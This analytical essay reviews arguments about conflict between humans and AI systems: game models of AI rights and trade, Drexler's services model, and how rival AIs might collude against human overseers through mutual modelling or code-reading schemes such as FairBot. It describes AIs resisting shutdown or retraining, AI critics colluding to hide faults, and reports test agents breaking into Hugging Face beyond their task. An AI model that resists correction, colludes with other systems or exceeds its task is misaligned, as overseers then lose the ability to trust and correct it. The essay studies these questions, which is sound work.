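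The argument assumes that AI systems worry about being robbed next, but a system that nobody can rob has no such worry. Assadi accepts this, and writes that a system able to kill everyone by itself and rebuild within days would have no practical reason not to steal everything, but he thinks such a system is unlikely. He relies on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating, and if it is below 1, progress dies down.

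Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has recently been above 1. But developers had more chips and data each year over that period. In an explosion, progress would be too fast to build many new chips, and the AI systems would have to produce their own data, which he thinks is possible for chess and impossible for geography. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 percent. He calls the estimates of *r* extremely noisy, so the final figure is a personal judgement.

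The legal protection Hanson describes depends on a balance of power among AI systems, because it requires several systems that each fear the others. Even then, it protects humans only if the systems treat human property and their own as the same kind of thing.

### Who owns an AI system now

AI systems currently own no property. Salib and Goldstein, whose account covers the law up to spring 2026, describe AI systems as the property of the companies that create them, like other software. An AI system has neither legal rights nor legal duties, however capable it is. Its owner may copy, change, limit or delete it, and the police and courts will support the owner against anyone who interferes. The owner also keeps whatever the system earns. People can break a promise to an AI system without penalty, because it cannot make a contract that a court would enforce. Newer AI laws put duties on people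 and companies. For example, a 2025 California law requires developers to test whether their strongest systems could help with weapons of mass destruction.

Corporations are a precedent for treating something that isn't human as a legal person. They have long been able to sign contracts, own property and go to court in their own names.

Salib and Goldstein think the present arrangement is dangerous if AI systems become about as capable as humans and have goals of their own. Suppose a company has an AI system whose goals overlap with its own by 40 percent, and could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The company will want to shut down or retrain the first system. Either would stop that system from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist. If it does, the government will side with the company. The company gets the benefit of the replacement, but everyone bears the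 risk of a violent response.

One model treats the relationship between humans and AIs as a game. Each side can attack, which means trying to permanently disable the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The payoffs represent how much each side values each outcome.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

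If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AIs do better by attacking in either case, and so do humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have gotten 3,000 each by ignoring each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

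The order of the payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's game matters more than their exact values. They assume that a successful attacker gains a lot, that attacks destroy part of what the sides are fighting over, that striking first is better than being struck, and that the world loses even more if both sides attack. Threatening AIs with punishment does not help in this game, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

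### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein show that promising AIs that nobody will delete them may not work as a remedy. In their version of this promise, humans still make the AIs work for them but treat them better, so the AIs get a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AIs now prefer this to the 1,000 they would get from fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone.

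But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such deal exists. Humans have to give the AIs more than 1,000 to keep them from fighting, which leaves humans with less than 2,999, so humans would rather leave the AIs alone. But AIs that expect to be left alone do better by attacking. The promise is also hard to believe, because every concession to the AIs leaves humans worse off and humans can take it back.

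Trade is different because both sides gain. Salib and Goldstein give the example of goods worth 1 to the seller and 6 to the buyer. If the buyer pays 3, each side gets a payoff of 3, compared with 1 if they don't trade. Without enforceable contracts, the buyer would do better to take the goods and not pay, so the seller won't deliver. With enforceable contracts, a cheat would lose in court, so both sides keep the bargain. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to have the right to make contracts. AIs also need the right to own property, since otherwise anyone could take what they earned, and the right to sue people who harm them, since otherwise a human could open negotiations with a threat.

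An AI system might develop a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. But humans and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after an attack there might be nobody left to sue and no court to hear the case. Small deals like the vaccine one would have to give both sides a reason not to attack, because an attack would end all of them.

In the model, 1,667 trades with a payoff of 3 each add up to 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides prefer trade if they expect it to continue indefinitely. They leave out discounting, which counts later gains for less than present ones, and write that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed.

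This is too generous to the model. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance after each trade that something will end the relationship. The two sides can then expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking, no matter how patient they are. Trade beats attack only if the chance of ending is below about 1 in 1,667 per trade. The model also gives an attacker a total of 5,000 regardless of how long the two have been trading, as if attacking wiped out all its earlier earnings. A real attacker would probably keep much of them. An AI system deciding whether to attack should therefore weigh the gains from future trade, which past trades do not increase.

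War is possible even when trade is worth more. If one side expects the other to attack, it does better to attack too, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each will settle for a hare if he doubts that the other will turn up. They use the same reasoning to answer the objection that laws don't matter between great powers. A law that gives AIs rights would show them what humans intend to do, even if nobody could force humans to obey it. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while humans could still exploit the AIs, because giving up that chance makes humans' intentions more believable. But an AI system should be able to look after itself before it gets these rights. The two cite a company's chatbot that a customer reportedly talked into an 80 percent discount on an £8,000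 order.

There is some evidence that trade reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis were more likely to vote for peace after researchers let them trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares. In both cases the two sides were human and neither was rapidly becoming more capable.

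The model assumes that humans still have something AIs want to buy. It also treats all AIs as one player, which Salib and Goldstein defend by saying that copies of one system might act together. In a world with many AI systems, however, AIs could trade with each other, and an AI system that attacked humans would lose only the human part of its trade. The model shows how trade might keep the peace between humans and a united group of AIs, but it does not include rivalry among AIs.

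Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal works only for moderately powerful AI systems, which humans cannot reliably control but which cannot easily defeat humans. With a system far more powerful than that, they write, "We are dead either way." Because a moderately powerful system could use its earnings to become far more powerful, they would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They would also make AI systems' property rights conditional on not buying weapons or political influence. Owning property would make it possible to punish an AI system, since it could lose that property.

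### Assadi's case for AI property

Assadi also wants AI systems to earn wages and own property, but his argument doesn't depend on them wanting human labour. An AI system with savings has a reason to protect the legal system that protects those savings, even if it never hires a human. His example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. It might like to turn the whole world into paperclips, but the revolution this would take could fail, and it could get a job and buy paperclips instead.

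Assadi thinks that denying AI systems rights would give them a common cause against humans. In the slave revolt that Spartacus led against Rome, the rebels crucified Roman prisoners, and after the revolution in Haiti, its first ruler ordered the killing of all the French there. If every AI system is somebody's property, the most natural division is between AIs and humans. The parallel is loose, since those slaves had suffered terribly and nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer. But the parallel doesn't require suffering if AI systems have goals that their owners prevent them from pursuing.

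He adds a commercial argument that Salib and Goldstein do not make. If an AI system could keep its wages, the company that trained it would recover its costs only if the system chose to pay them back. Companies would therefore have more reason to build AI systems that share their goals.

Assadi's two benefits conflict, because companies would make the most money from AI systems that hand over all their wages, and a system that keeps nothing has nothing to lose in a revolution. The benefits can coexist if the systems pay back their training costs and keep the rest, but a company would have little reason to stop taking wages once those costs were repaid.

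### What happens when power shifts quickly

All these proposals require the parties to trust that arrangements made now will be honoured later. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains why rapid progress in AI makes that hard. It uses a standard model from political science in which two sides divide a pot of resources, and a war would destroy part of the pot. Because of that loss, there is always some division that both sides prefer to fighting. Rational opponents should go to war only if they disagree about who would win or face a commitment problem.

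Suppose humans and AIs are dividing a pot of 100 this year and another next year. A war would destroy 20 percent of both, and the winner would take the rest. If humans fight this year, they have a 90 percent chance of winning, so they can expect 72 from each pot, or 144 in total. If they wait, the AIs become much stronger and have a 90 percent chance of winning next year. The AIs could then expect 72 from a war, so they would not accept less, and humans would get at most 28. Even if the AIs gave humans the entire pot this year, humans would get at most 128 in total. Humans therefore do better by attacking now, and AIs that expect this have a reason to attack first.

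If the AIs' chance of winning rises only to 40 percent, humans could expect 48 from a war next year and would not settle for less. With the whole pot this year, they would have at least 148 in total, more than the 144 they could expect from fighting now, so a peaceful deal is possible. In the faster case, the AIs could in principle prevent a war by promising to take less than 72 next year, but nobody could make them keep the promise.

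Goldstein gives reasons to expect the faster case. AI systems become more capable as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain an ability suddenly, and they increasingly help to build their successors. One historical precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. He also notes that some deals themselves shift power. AIs become a little more powerful if humans let them improve themselves a little, and less powerful if they accept an off-switch. This makes it hard to see how AIs would agree to the ban on self-improvement that he and Salib want to attach to AI rights.

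Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can prevent war between AIs and humans because each deal leaves both sides better off. But their model assumes that the value of an attack stays the same in every round. If AIs become more likely to win each year, their expected gain from attacking grows too, and trade prevents war only if it becomes more valuable about as quickly. Salib and Goldstein admit that giving AIs rights might only postpone a war until the AIs were stronger. They suggest, among other things, that humans build a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Using it would hurt AIs more than humans, and AIs would lose a lot by attacking even if they were sure to win.

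Hanson's mechanism is less vulnerable to a shift in power between humans and AIs, because the AIs' fear of each other protects human property, but a shift among the AIs could still undermine it. If one system pulls far enough ahead, it no longer needs the rule that protects the others, and humans lose their protection too. Speed is also a problem, because Hanson wants contract enforcement to be so entrenched that later generations dare not disturb it. That took human societies a very long time, and AI systems cannot yet sign contracts of their own.

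## Can advanced AI be supplied as services without a unified agent?

Hanson's argument starts from AI systems that have their own goals and possessions. Drexler doubts that anyone needs to build such systems. He thinks people could get the benefits of advanced AI from a large collection of services, so humans would be AI's customers rather than a weaker group living alongside it.

### The 2019 report

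Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from how people make AI systems. Engineers design a training method, gather data, then train, test and release a system. The released version is fixed software that can work without learning anything new. Because humans learn as they work, people tend to assume that a very intelligent machine must keep changing itself as it works. Drexler imagines an expert whom a drug has stopped from forming long-term memories. She could still solve hard problems, and people would still call her intelligent.

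He then turns from what a system is to what it does for a client, which he calls a service. His main example is a translation system, which takes in a text, produces another text and stops. It may need broad knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry to handle difficult passages. But if its developers train it for both quality and efficiency, it will use its computing power only on the passage it is translating. The task is bounded in scope, budget and time.

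A standard worry about powerful agents is that a goal stretching indefinitely into the future, such as maximising paperclips, gives them reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching them off. A system with a bounded task, such as translation, would be slower and more expensive if it did these things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Writers often cite it to warn that a highly intelligent machine could have terrible goals, but Drexler points out that it could equally have a small goal that it soon completes.

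A collection of bounded services can still be general if it includes services that develop new ones. Suppose an archive wants software that reads eighteenth-century land registers, and none exists. Development services would interpret the request, clarify it with the archivists, then build the software, test it and monitor it for errors. No single system has to be able to do everything. Drexler regards the whole arrangement, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), as a form of general intelligence.

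Drexler also explains rapid progress in AI without a unified agent. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and later writers such as Yudkowsky pictured one system rewriting itself. Drexler argues instead that advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. That research consists of fairly separate jobs, such as improving training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do all the others. The feedback loop could become very fast while each system in it stayed fixed after its release. Putting the whole loop inside one agent would still require building every part, with the extra work of combining them.

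Drexler claims that general-purpose agents offer "no compelling value" because anyone able to build an agent that transforms itself could more easily use the same techniques to build services, including the service of making new ones. He finds it hard to see what the unstable agent would add. He has no objection to agents that carry out particular tasks, which he counts among the products that services would make. He thinks somebody may eventually build a dangerous self-transforming agent, and hopes that by then other people will have security services strong enough to contain it.

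### Building a hospital

In later articles, Drexler worked out how people could use AI for large projects without putting one system in charge. He calls this an agency architecture, modeled on a government agency or a company. AI Prospects divides the work into four roles, and Drexler gives building a factory and developing a drug as examples of such projects.

Suppose a city wants to build a 300-bed hospital on a particular site within a fixed budget. It gives this goal to several AI models as a prompt, and each drafts a few plans. Other models check the plans for faults, and one finds that the cheapest plan puts the emergency generators in a basement that floods. The city discards most of the drafts, and no model has a stake in whether the city picks a plan it drafted.

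The city council then chooses a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to point out problems. Specialised agents carry out the plan in small pieces. One must order the steel by March within a set budget, and another schedules the electricians. A fourth group of systems compares invoices with deliveries, checks the work against fire regulations and reports to the council. If the price of steel jumps, the council can reconsider its choice. *Role Architectures*, an article about using language models this way, recommends episodic tasks, which have a definite beginning and end, to keep the models focused and predictable.

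A single agent given the whole job would instead make its plans internally, possibly in a form nobody could read, and might treat the council's second thoughts as an obstacle. In an agency, revising the plan is a normal part of the work. Humans already organise difficult work this way. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of his newsletter, notes that people have reached the Moon without any one person understanding the whole project.

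The council is in charge only if it understands what it is choosing. It will probably depend on the critics to find problems like the flooded basement, so its control is limited by how independent the critics are from the models that drew up the plans.

### Would agents win anyway?

A tool AI answers questions or makes recommendations and leaves people to act. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. First, a system that acts by itself saves the time and wages of the people who would otherwise approve and carry out its suggestions. Second, the ability to choose actions makes a system better at thinking, because it can decide which data to learn from, when to look something up and how long to work on a problem. Even a developer who only wanted good answers would therefore have a reason to build an agent.

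Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) of the CAIS report raised a similar doubt. People constantly decide which books to read and whose advice to seek, and Alexander wondered whether AI systems could always avoid making such choices. Leading models now run searches and test code before they answer, which supports Branwen's second point.

Drexler replies to the first point by separating tactics from strategy. Faster reactions can win on a battlefield or in a market, so he expects people to hand tactical control to AI systems despite the risks. He sees little reason to hand over strategic decisions, which have higher stakes, depend less on speed and leave time for people to evaluate advice.

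Requiring human approval works less well when the rest of the work is fast. Suppose a project needs 40 consecutive human approvals that take two days each. They would add at most 80 days, or about 4 percent, to a hospital that takes five years to build. If agents could finish a software project in ten days, the same approvals would stretch it to 90 days, and a rival who skipped them would win easily. High-speed trading already faces this pressure. Regulators say that trading programs running without human supervision contributed to the brief US stock market crash of May 2010, though others credit the programs with the quick recovery.

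Wei Dai also thought that unified agents would have real advantages. One reviewer weighed his objections using the example of curing cancer. A unified agent could do the whole task alone once asked. Drexler would want people to break the task into steps, with help from AI, so that they could reject any step they couldn't evaluate. Otherwise the system might decide that freezing patients counts as a cure. The reviewer guessed that this would delay the cure by hours to months and that most people would accept the delay. But companies in a race might not. By Dai's argument about economies of scale, separate services would also have to put more work into specifying and checking each other's work than copies of one agent would.

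Some writers think that people would give up little by avoiding general agents. Keep The Future Human points out that many of the most capable systems, including those that recognise speech, play games or make scientific predictions, are narrow. Even if society as a whole would lose little from a ban on general agents, each company would still be tempted to break it.

### Too weak, or an agent after all

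Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that splitting AI into services doesn't divide up the danger. He expects that either no service will contain whatever makes intelligence powerful, and the collection won't be able to do anything that matters, or one service will contain it, and its developers will face the whole problem of controlling an advanced AI within that service.

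The AI researcher Richard Ngo framed the same objection as a tradeoff. It is harder to ensure that each service is safe when the services are more powerful, and harder to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent when they are less powerful. In the hospital example, a model that could finish the building two years early would need to understand contractors, inspectors and local politics, and could use that understanding to identify which inspector takes bribes. A commenter on *Bounded AI might be viable* likewise thought it hard, with present knowledge, to get very strong reasoning in one narrow domain without also getting general reasoning.

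Drexler says that an agency divides up roles and that very capable general models could fill any or all of them. The designer limits each model's job, what it knows and whom it can communicate with, rather than its capability. Drexler thus accepts the second half of Soares's dilemma, since one part may well be as capable as the agent that Soares fears. Safety then depends on the other parts catching its misbehavior, which they will not do if they are colluding with it. To prevent collusion, Drexler relies on the scheme of diverse, non-cooperating systems that he discussed with Minsky.

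His other protection is that an agency must write out its plans so that other systems can carry them out. Someone replied to *The Open Agency Model* that any sensible unified system would write out its plans too, and that a written plan isn't enough without some way to examine what goes on inside the model. This is a good point, because a plan can be readable and still leave out the reason it recommends one supplier.

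Ngo did describe a way services could come first. AI might keep succeeding wherever training data is plentiful without learning to reason generally. It could then learn from court documents to imitate most of what lawyers do, without understanding law as they do, and society might change enormously before any AI became a dangerous adversary. The general models of 2026 make this less likely, though it may still happen in some professions.

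### Services that hit the wrong target

Even perfectly obedient services could make things worse. Alexander's review relays a concern from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, that AI will naturally be better at pursuing measurable aims than vague ones. For example, a company can train a service to get more clicks much more easily than it can train one to give readers something worth their time. AI would then give more power to people who want clicks or profit than to people who want a good life for themselves and their neighbours.

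In the hospital example, the number of beds, the cost and the opening date are easy to measure. It is harder to measure whether frightened patients can find their way around, and a plan could score very well on the first three and still produce a miserable hospital.

Drexler's partial answer is to train AI systems to predict what people would approve or disapprove of, using news, fiction, law, philosophy and advice columns. In 2023 he revisited his report and wrote that large language models could already make such predictions. They would probably object to a plan for a hospital with no signs. But predicted approval is another measurable target, and a service trained to win it may learn to write plans that merely sound kind. Drexler acknowledged in the 2019 report that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing in perverse ways.

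### The 2019 picture and AI in late 2026

Drexler doesn't want people to treat him as a forecaster. He describes his recent work as conditional analysis, which asks what would have to be true for things to go well. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* says he has almost entirely stopped predicting when technologies will arrive. But his 2019 report claimed that AI development was already heading towards comprehensive services, so it's reasonable to check that claim.

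**General models.** The report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, says the report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. Instead, companies trained a few general models and adapted them to thousands of tasks. Drexler admitted in 2023 that he had envisioned specialised systems. He also admitted that language models significantly weaken his argument that general agents would be more complex to build than services, though he did not think they settle the matter.

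Drexler's defence is that generality makes specialisation easier, since a developer can turn one model into a tutor or a programmer with some extra training or a different prompt. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, from June 2025, he argues that even being a generalist is becoming a specialised role, as some models direct others. But a general model working as a translator keeps its other abilities, so it is safe only if its instructions and permissions hold, whereas a system that can only translate is safe because it lacks those abilities. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a February 2026 paper, urges the field to specialise rather than strive for generality, which would be largely unnecessary advice if Drexler's original picture had come true.

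The research organisation METR estimates the longest tasks an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Drexler wrote in 2023 that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought and that people would probably build them. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he maintains that what companies call "agentic" systems mostly organise work on particular tasks and have no independent goals.

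That is a fair description of an agent that spends a day fixing a program and then stops. Drexler's further claim, that bounded tasks don't lead systems to seek things like resources and freedom from control, is more doubtful. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had a bounded task, a test of their hacking skills, but they did not stay within its limits. METR's investigation in August found that they seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the test would be scored. Drexler could answer that a properly bounded objective would penalise side effects and that this one evidently didn't. But developers would then have to get that right for every task, and calling a system a service wouldn't ensure that they did.

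Drexler expected a great variety of AI systems. Companies do divide work among many agents, much as an agency divides it among its staff, but one model may fill all the roles. *AI & Humans* (2026) says that an organisation can enlist as many AI workers as it needs and set them to work immediately, and that the hard part is giving each one something useful and different to do.

In 2023 people argued about whether GPT-4 counted for or against Drexler. One side noted that its copies had the same memories and mostly the same values, and showed no sign of the factions one would expect in a society of separate systems. The other replied that GPT-4 was a bounded service and that nobody had seen its copies working together towards a long-term goal. The Hugging Face attack weakens that reply, since hundreds of agents worked together, though over days rather than years. Drexler thinks developers can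 make copies different enough through training and prompting. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes overlap more as the models become more capable, which makes this harder to count on.

**AI in AI research.** Drexler's predictions were most accurate here. His 2019 examples were modest, such as programs that searched for better neural network designs within human-set limits. In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In *Research Acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says that its "automated research intern" now does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Both companies are describing their own products,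 but this is close to what Drexler predicted. AI is speeding up a research process that involves many systems and people, and no single system has rewritten itself and escaped human control.

Drexler was less right about what kind of system would do the work. A general agent, not a set of narrow tools, now helps to build its own successor. He asks in the *Framework* where the "self" is in such self-improvement, and each released Claude is indeed a fixed object. But a version with a hidden goal would be in a good position to pass it on. The Hugging Face agents were also still in testing, which makes it harder to accept his view that basic AI research can safely run fast with little human guidance as long as people manage the applications carefully.

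Drexler's *Framework* says that developments have continued to move in his direction. That is partly because his position has become very broad. Once general models can provide the services, and long-running agents are themselves treated as services, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

### What the services picture protects

The services model is useful even if it is only partly right. It shows that very capable AI doesn't need open-ended goals, so developers who give a system such goals are making a choice that regulators can ask them to justify. Regulators can also ask about a system's memory, its permissions and the other systems it can contact, without first settling whether it is "an agent". Splitting up the work should make failures smaller too. If the agent ordering steel for the hospital goes wrong, the city may lose its steel budget, but not the money for wages,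 which the agent can't access.

Services could also help defend against dangerous agents. Alexander imagines services that detect a rogue AI and plan how to stop it. This would work only if responsible people had these services before someone careless built such an agent, and if the services were good enough to defeat it. Drexler has never claimed that the services approach would make such agents impossible. One early reviewer was about 50 percent confident that the approach, combined with normal vigilance by developers, would prevent a global catastrophe.

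Of the three tests, services help most with domination, because a world that runs on bounded tasks contains fewer systems that would try to take over. They also help with collusion if the parts are independent. They don't address the share test, because a service helps its client, and Drexler allows a client to be another computer program. The same services could build a public hospital for a city or, equally well, a private clinic for its ten richest families. Drexler notes that the organisations using AI services might eagerly pursue power and resources even if the services never did, and AI Prospects adds that many of the risks of AI have no technical solution. After watching a video of Drexler presenting his ideas, one commenter feared that a few people with the highest level of access would become rulers whom nobody could overthrow.

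In the *Framework*, Drexler's main reason for optimism about conflict is that AI could make the world enormously richer. Suppose that each tenfold increase in wealth adds one unit to a person's or country's satisfaction. If the economy grows a thousandfold, everyone who keeps the same share gains three units. Raising one's share from 50 to 90 percent adds only about a quarter of a unit, so a great power would be foolish to risk the growth in a fight over the rest. But a person whose share falls from 1 percent to 0.001 percent during that growth ends up no richer, and if her share falls further, she ends up poorer. Drexler's argument gives the powers that already hold large shares a reason not to fight each other, but no reason to leave her a share.

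## Could rival AI systems strike a deal that leaves humans out?

In the hospital example, the city relies on AI critics to mention that the basement floods. If the critics have agreed to keep quiet, the council will approve a bad plan and believe it has been careful.

### Drexler's six conditions

In his 2019 report, Drexler asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a very capable and entirely selfish AI system. His answer, reprinted in AI Prospects, is a list of six conditions that make collusion easier and the six opposite conditions that make it harder.

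| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number | few systems have to join | many systems have to join |
| Defectors | the plot works without everyone | one defector ruins it |
| Similarity | the systems share histories and goals | their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| Communication | any system can contact any other | messages pass through a few limited channels |
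| Repetition | the systems deal with each other again and again and can see what the others did | each system makes a single decision that the others can barely observe |
| Shared knowledge | all of them know that these conditions hold | they lack common knowledge of their situation |

Drexler thinks ordinary good engineering produces what the right-hand column describes. A city that wants a good hospital will ask several different models for plans, since the best of five is usually better than the first. It will also use varied critics, since any one of them can expose a fault. Engineers like to limit the connections between components, because a system in which everything depends on everything else is hard to fix. They also like fixed models that treat each question as a fresh problem, because the results are more stable. A model trained to check fire regulations doesn't need to be told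 who drew up the plans.

The number of defectors a plot can survive probably matters more than the number of systems. Suppose each of twenty systems has a 90 percent chance of joining a plot, independently of the others. If the plot needs all twenty, it succeeds about 12 percent of the time. If it can survive up to five refusals, it succeeds about 99 percent of the time. If the twenty are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 90 percent in both cases.

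One of Drexler's readers made a similar point about dictators, who often keep their inner circles small because a rebel can find enough followers more easily in a large one. Adding members helps the dictator only if each new member is likely to report a plot and somebody will act on the report.

Drexler also points out that engineers can do things to software that nobody can do to human conspirators, such as saving a system's state and running it again with different inputs to see what it would have done. A system that knows about such tests can't be sure that an invitation to conspire is real. Engineers can also deny a system access to a clock, which makes it hard to time a joint action.

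Drexler claims only that engineers can build groups of AI systems that won't collude, so an example of a group that would collude doesn't refute him. This logic is fair, but readers replied that safety depends on which groups companies actually build. Companies put their models on the internet, where it is hard to control which systems talk to each other. The leading models also learn from much the same text, so it is hard to keep them ignorant of their situation. He agreed that designers must often treat a group of copies as one source of information, which is a demanding rule when one model may fill every role in an agency.

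### Would smarter systems find a way around the conditions?

In 2022, Drexler noted on an online forum that Paul Christiano had examined the case for inevitable collusion among AI systems in 2015. He complained that he had still seen no explicit argument for it.

Yudkowsky replied that if twenty systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, it would be hubris to think that people could make them betray each other, since they might find a strategy nobody had thought of. He didn't offer or expect a proof, because some possible set of twenty superintelligent systems would surely fail to cooperate. He was asking which systems current training methods are likely to produce.

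He also suggested how the cooperation might work. Each system could imagine the range of minds the others might have, estimate how likely they are to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate is high enough. The systems could have different goals, as long as they had something to gain from working together and some insight into how the others think.

The idea that players can cooperate by understanding each other is older than AI safety. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces one version to Anatol Rapoport, who argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. Just as two good students will get the same answer to the same sum, a player who knows that the other reasons exactly as she does can expect the other to cooperate if she does. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is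 sound, and Barasz and colleagues call it controversial, "to say the least", that similar ability is enough.

Yudkowsky argues that humans can't join such a pact because they can't model the AI systems well enough to know when cooperation is safe. If humans could, he adds, they wouldn't need to set up rival systems, because they could negotiate with a single one. Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that the AI systems can't predict every human well either. He compares the situation to three suspects whom the police question separately. Two of them know each other so well that they invent the same alibi without discussing it. They have nothing against the third suspect, but he looks like the liar because his story doesn't match theirs.

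This argument works only if each system is confident that the others will cooperate if and only if it does, which is a demanding condition. Better reasoning would make the systems agree more about facts, but it would also make them better at seeming trustworthy. Ruthenis answers that if betrayal were a good strategy, all the systems would discover it and none could profit, so good reasoners would settle on cooperation. That explains why they would all want to be trustworthy, but not how any of them could check that the others are.

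The penalty for being caught could also discourage a deal. Another reader of Drexler's post pointed out that people would stop using a model they caught lying. If one of twenty systems told the truth, the ones that lied would lose their users, so each would have a reason to tell the truth first. But this works only if humans can tell which system is being truthful.

Yudkowsky accepted that engineers might keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, but asked how anyone would then use those systems to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that people should use them to design and test defences, and build the defences before the stronger systems arrive. Yudkowsky thought it would be safer to have one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. Drexler's scheme has the drawback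 that AI systems must think about deception to watch each other for it, although a system that never thinks about minds can't check other AI systems.

### Reading each other's code

Unlike human conspirators, software can show its own instructions. Some game theorists have worked out what follows if AI systems can read each other's code before they act.

Analyses of collusion between AI systems usually start with the prisoner's dilemma, the game that Salib and Goldstein used for humans and AIs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI systems that are supposed to report each other. Two systems "cooperate" by keeping quiet about a plot and "cheat" by reporting it. Each system gets 2 if both keep quiet and 0 if both report. If only one reports, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. Humans want both to report,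 and both will if they play only once and can't see inside each other.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the game by letting each player submit a program that can read the other's. Suppose both submit the same program, which compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical and cheats otherwise. Each player then gets 2. A player who switches to any other program will be cheated and get at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Cooperation is then stable even though the players play only once and no court or other third party enforces it.

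Tennenholtz also proved that players who can read each other's programs can sustain any possible outcome that gives every player at least what it could secure if all the others turned against it. These outcomes include very unequal deals, so reading code makes agreement possible but doesn't determine what the players will agree on. The guaranteed minimum applies only to players, so if two AI systems play this game over something that belongs to humans, the humans are guaranteed nothing.

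Tennenholtz's program is easy to break. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't change what the program does, is enough to make the two copies cheat each other. Barasz and colleagues expected a population of such programs to split into cliques, each cheating the others.

Barasz and colleagues found a sturdier approach, a program called FairBot that cooperates if it can prove mathematically that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise cheats. As long as its method of proof is sound, nobody can exploit it. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each needs a proof about the other, so it seems they could get stuck and cheat.

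Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this "if" sentence, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the same derivation in more detail. The argument still works if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages.

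FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely cheat that program. Barasz and colleagues regarded this as a waste, so they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would cheat a program that always cheats. PrudentBots cooperate with each other and with FairBots, but they cheat the program that cooperates with everyone. This is bad for humans, because people who can't tell an honest AI system from a dishonest one will treat both alike, and a system then loses nothing by cheating them.

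Nobody can yet write a FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove the other side will cooperate, for real AI systems. A large language model is an enormous set of numbers, and there is no known way to prove in advance what it will do. Even simple programs are hard to analyse. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing an opponent's code was so unreliable in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament that the top finishers ignored it. A conspirator would also have to verify that the code it was shown was the code the other system was running.

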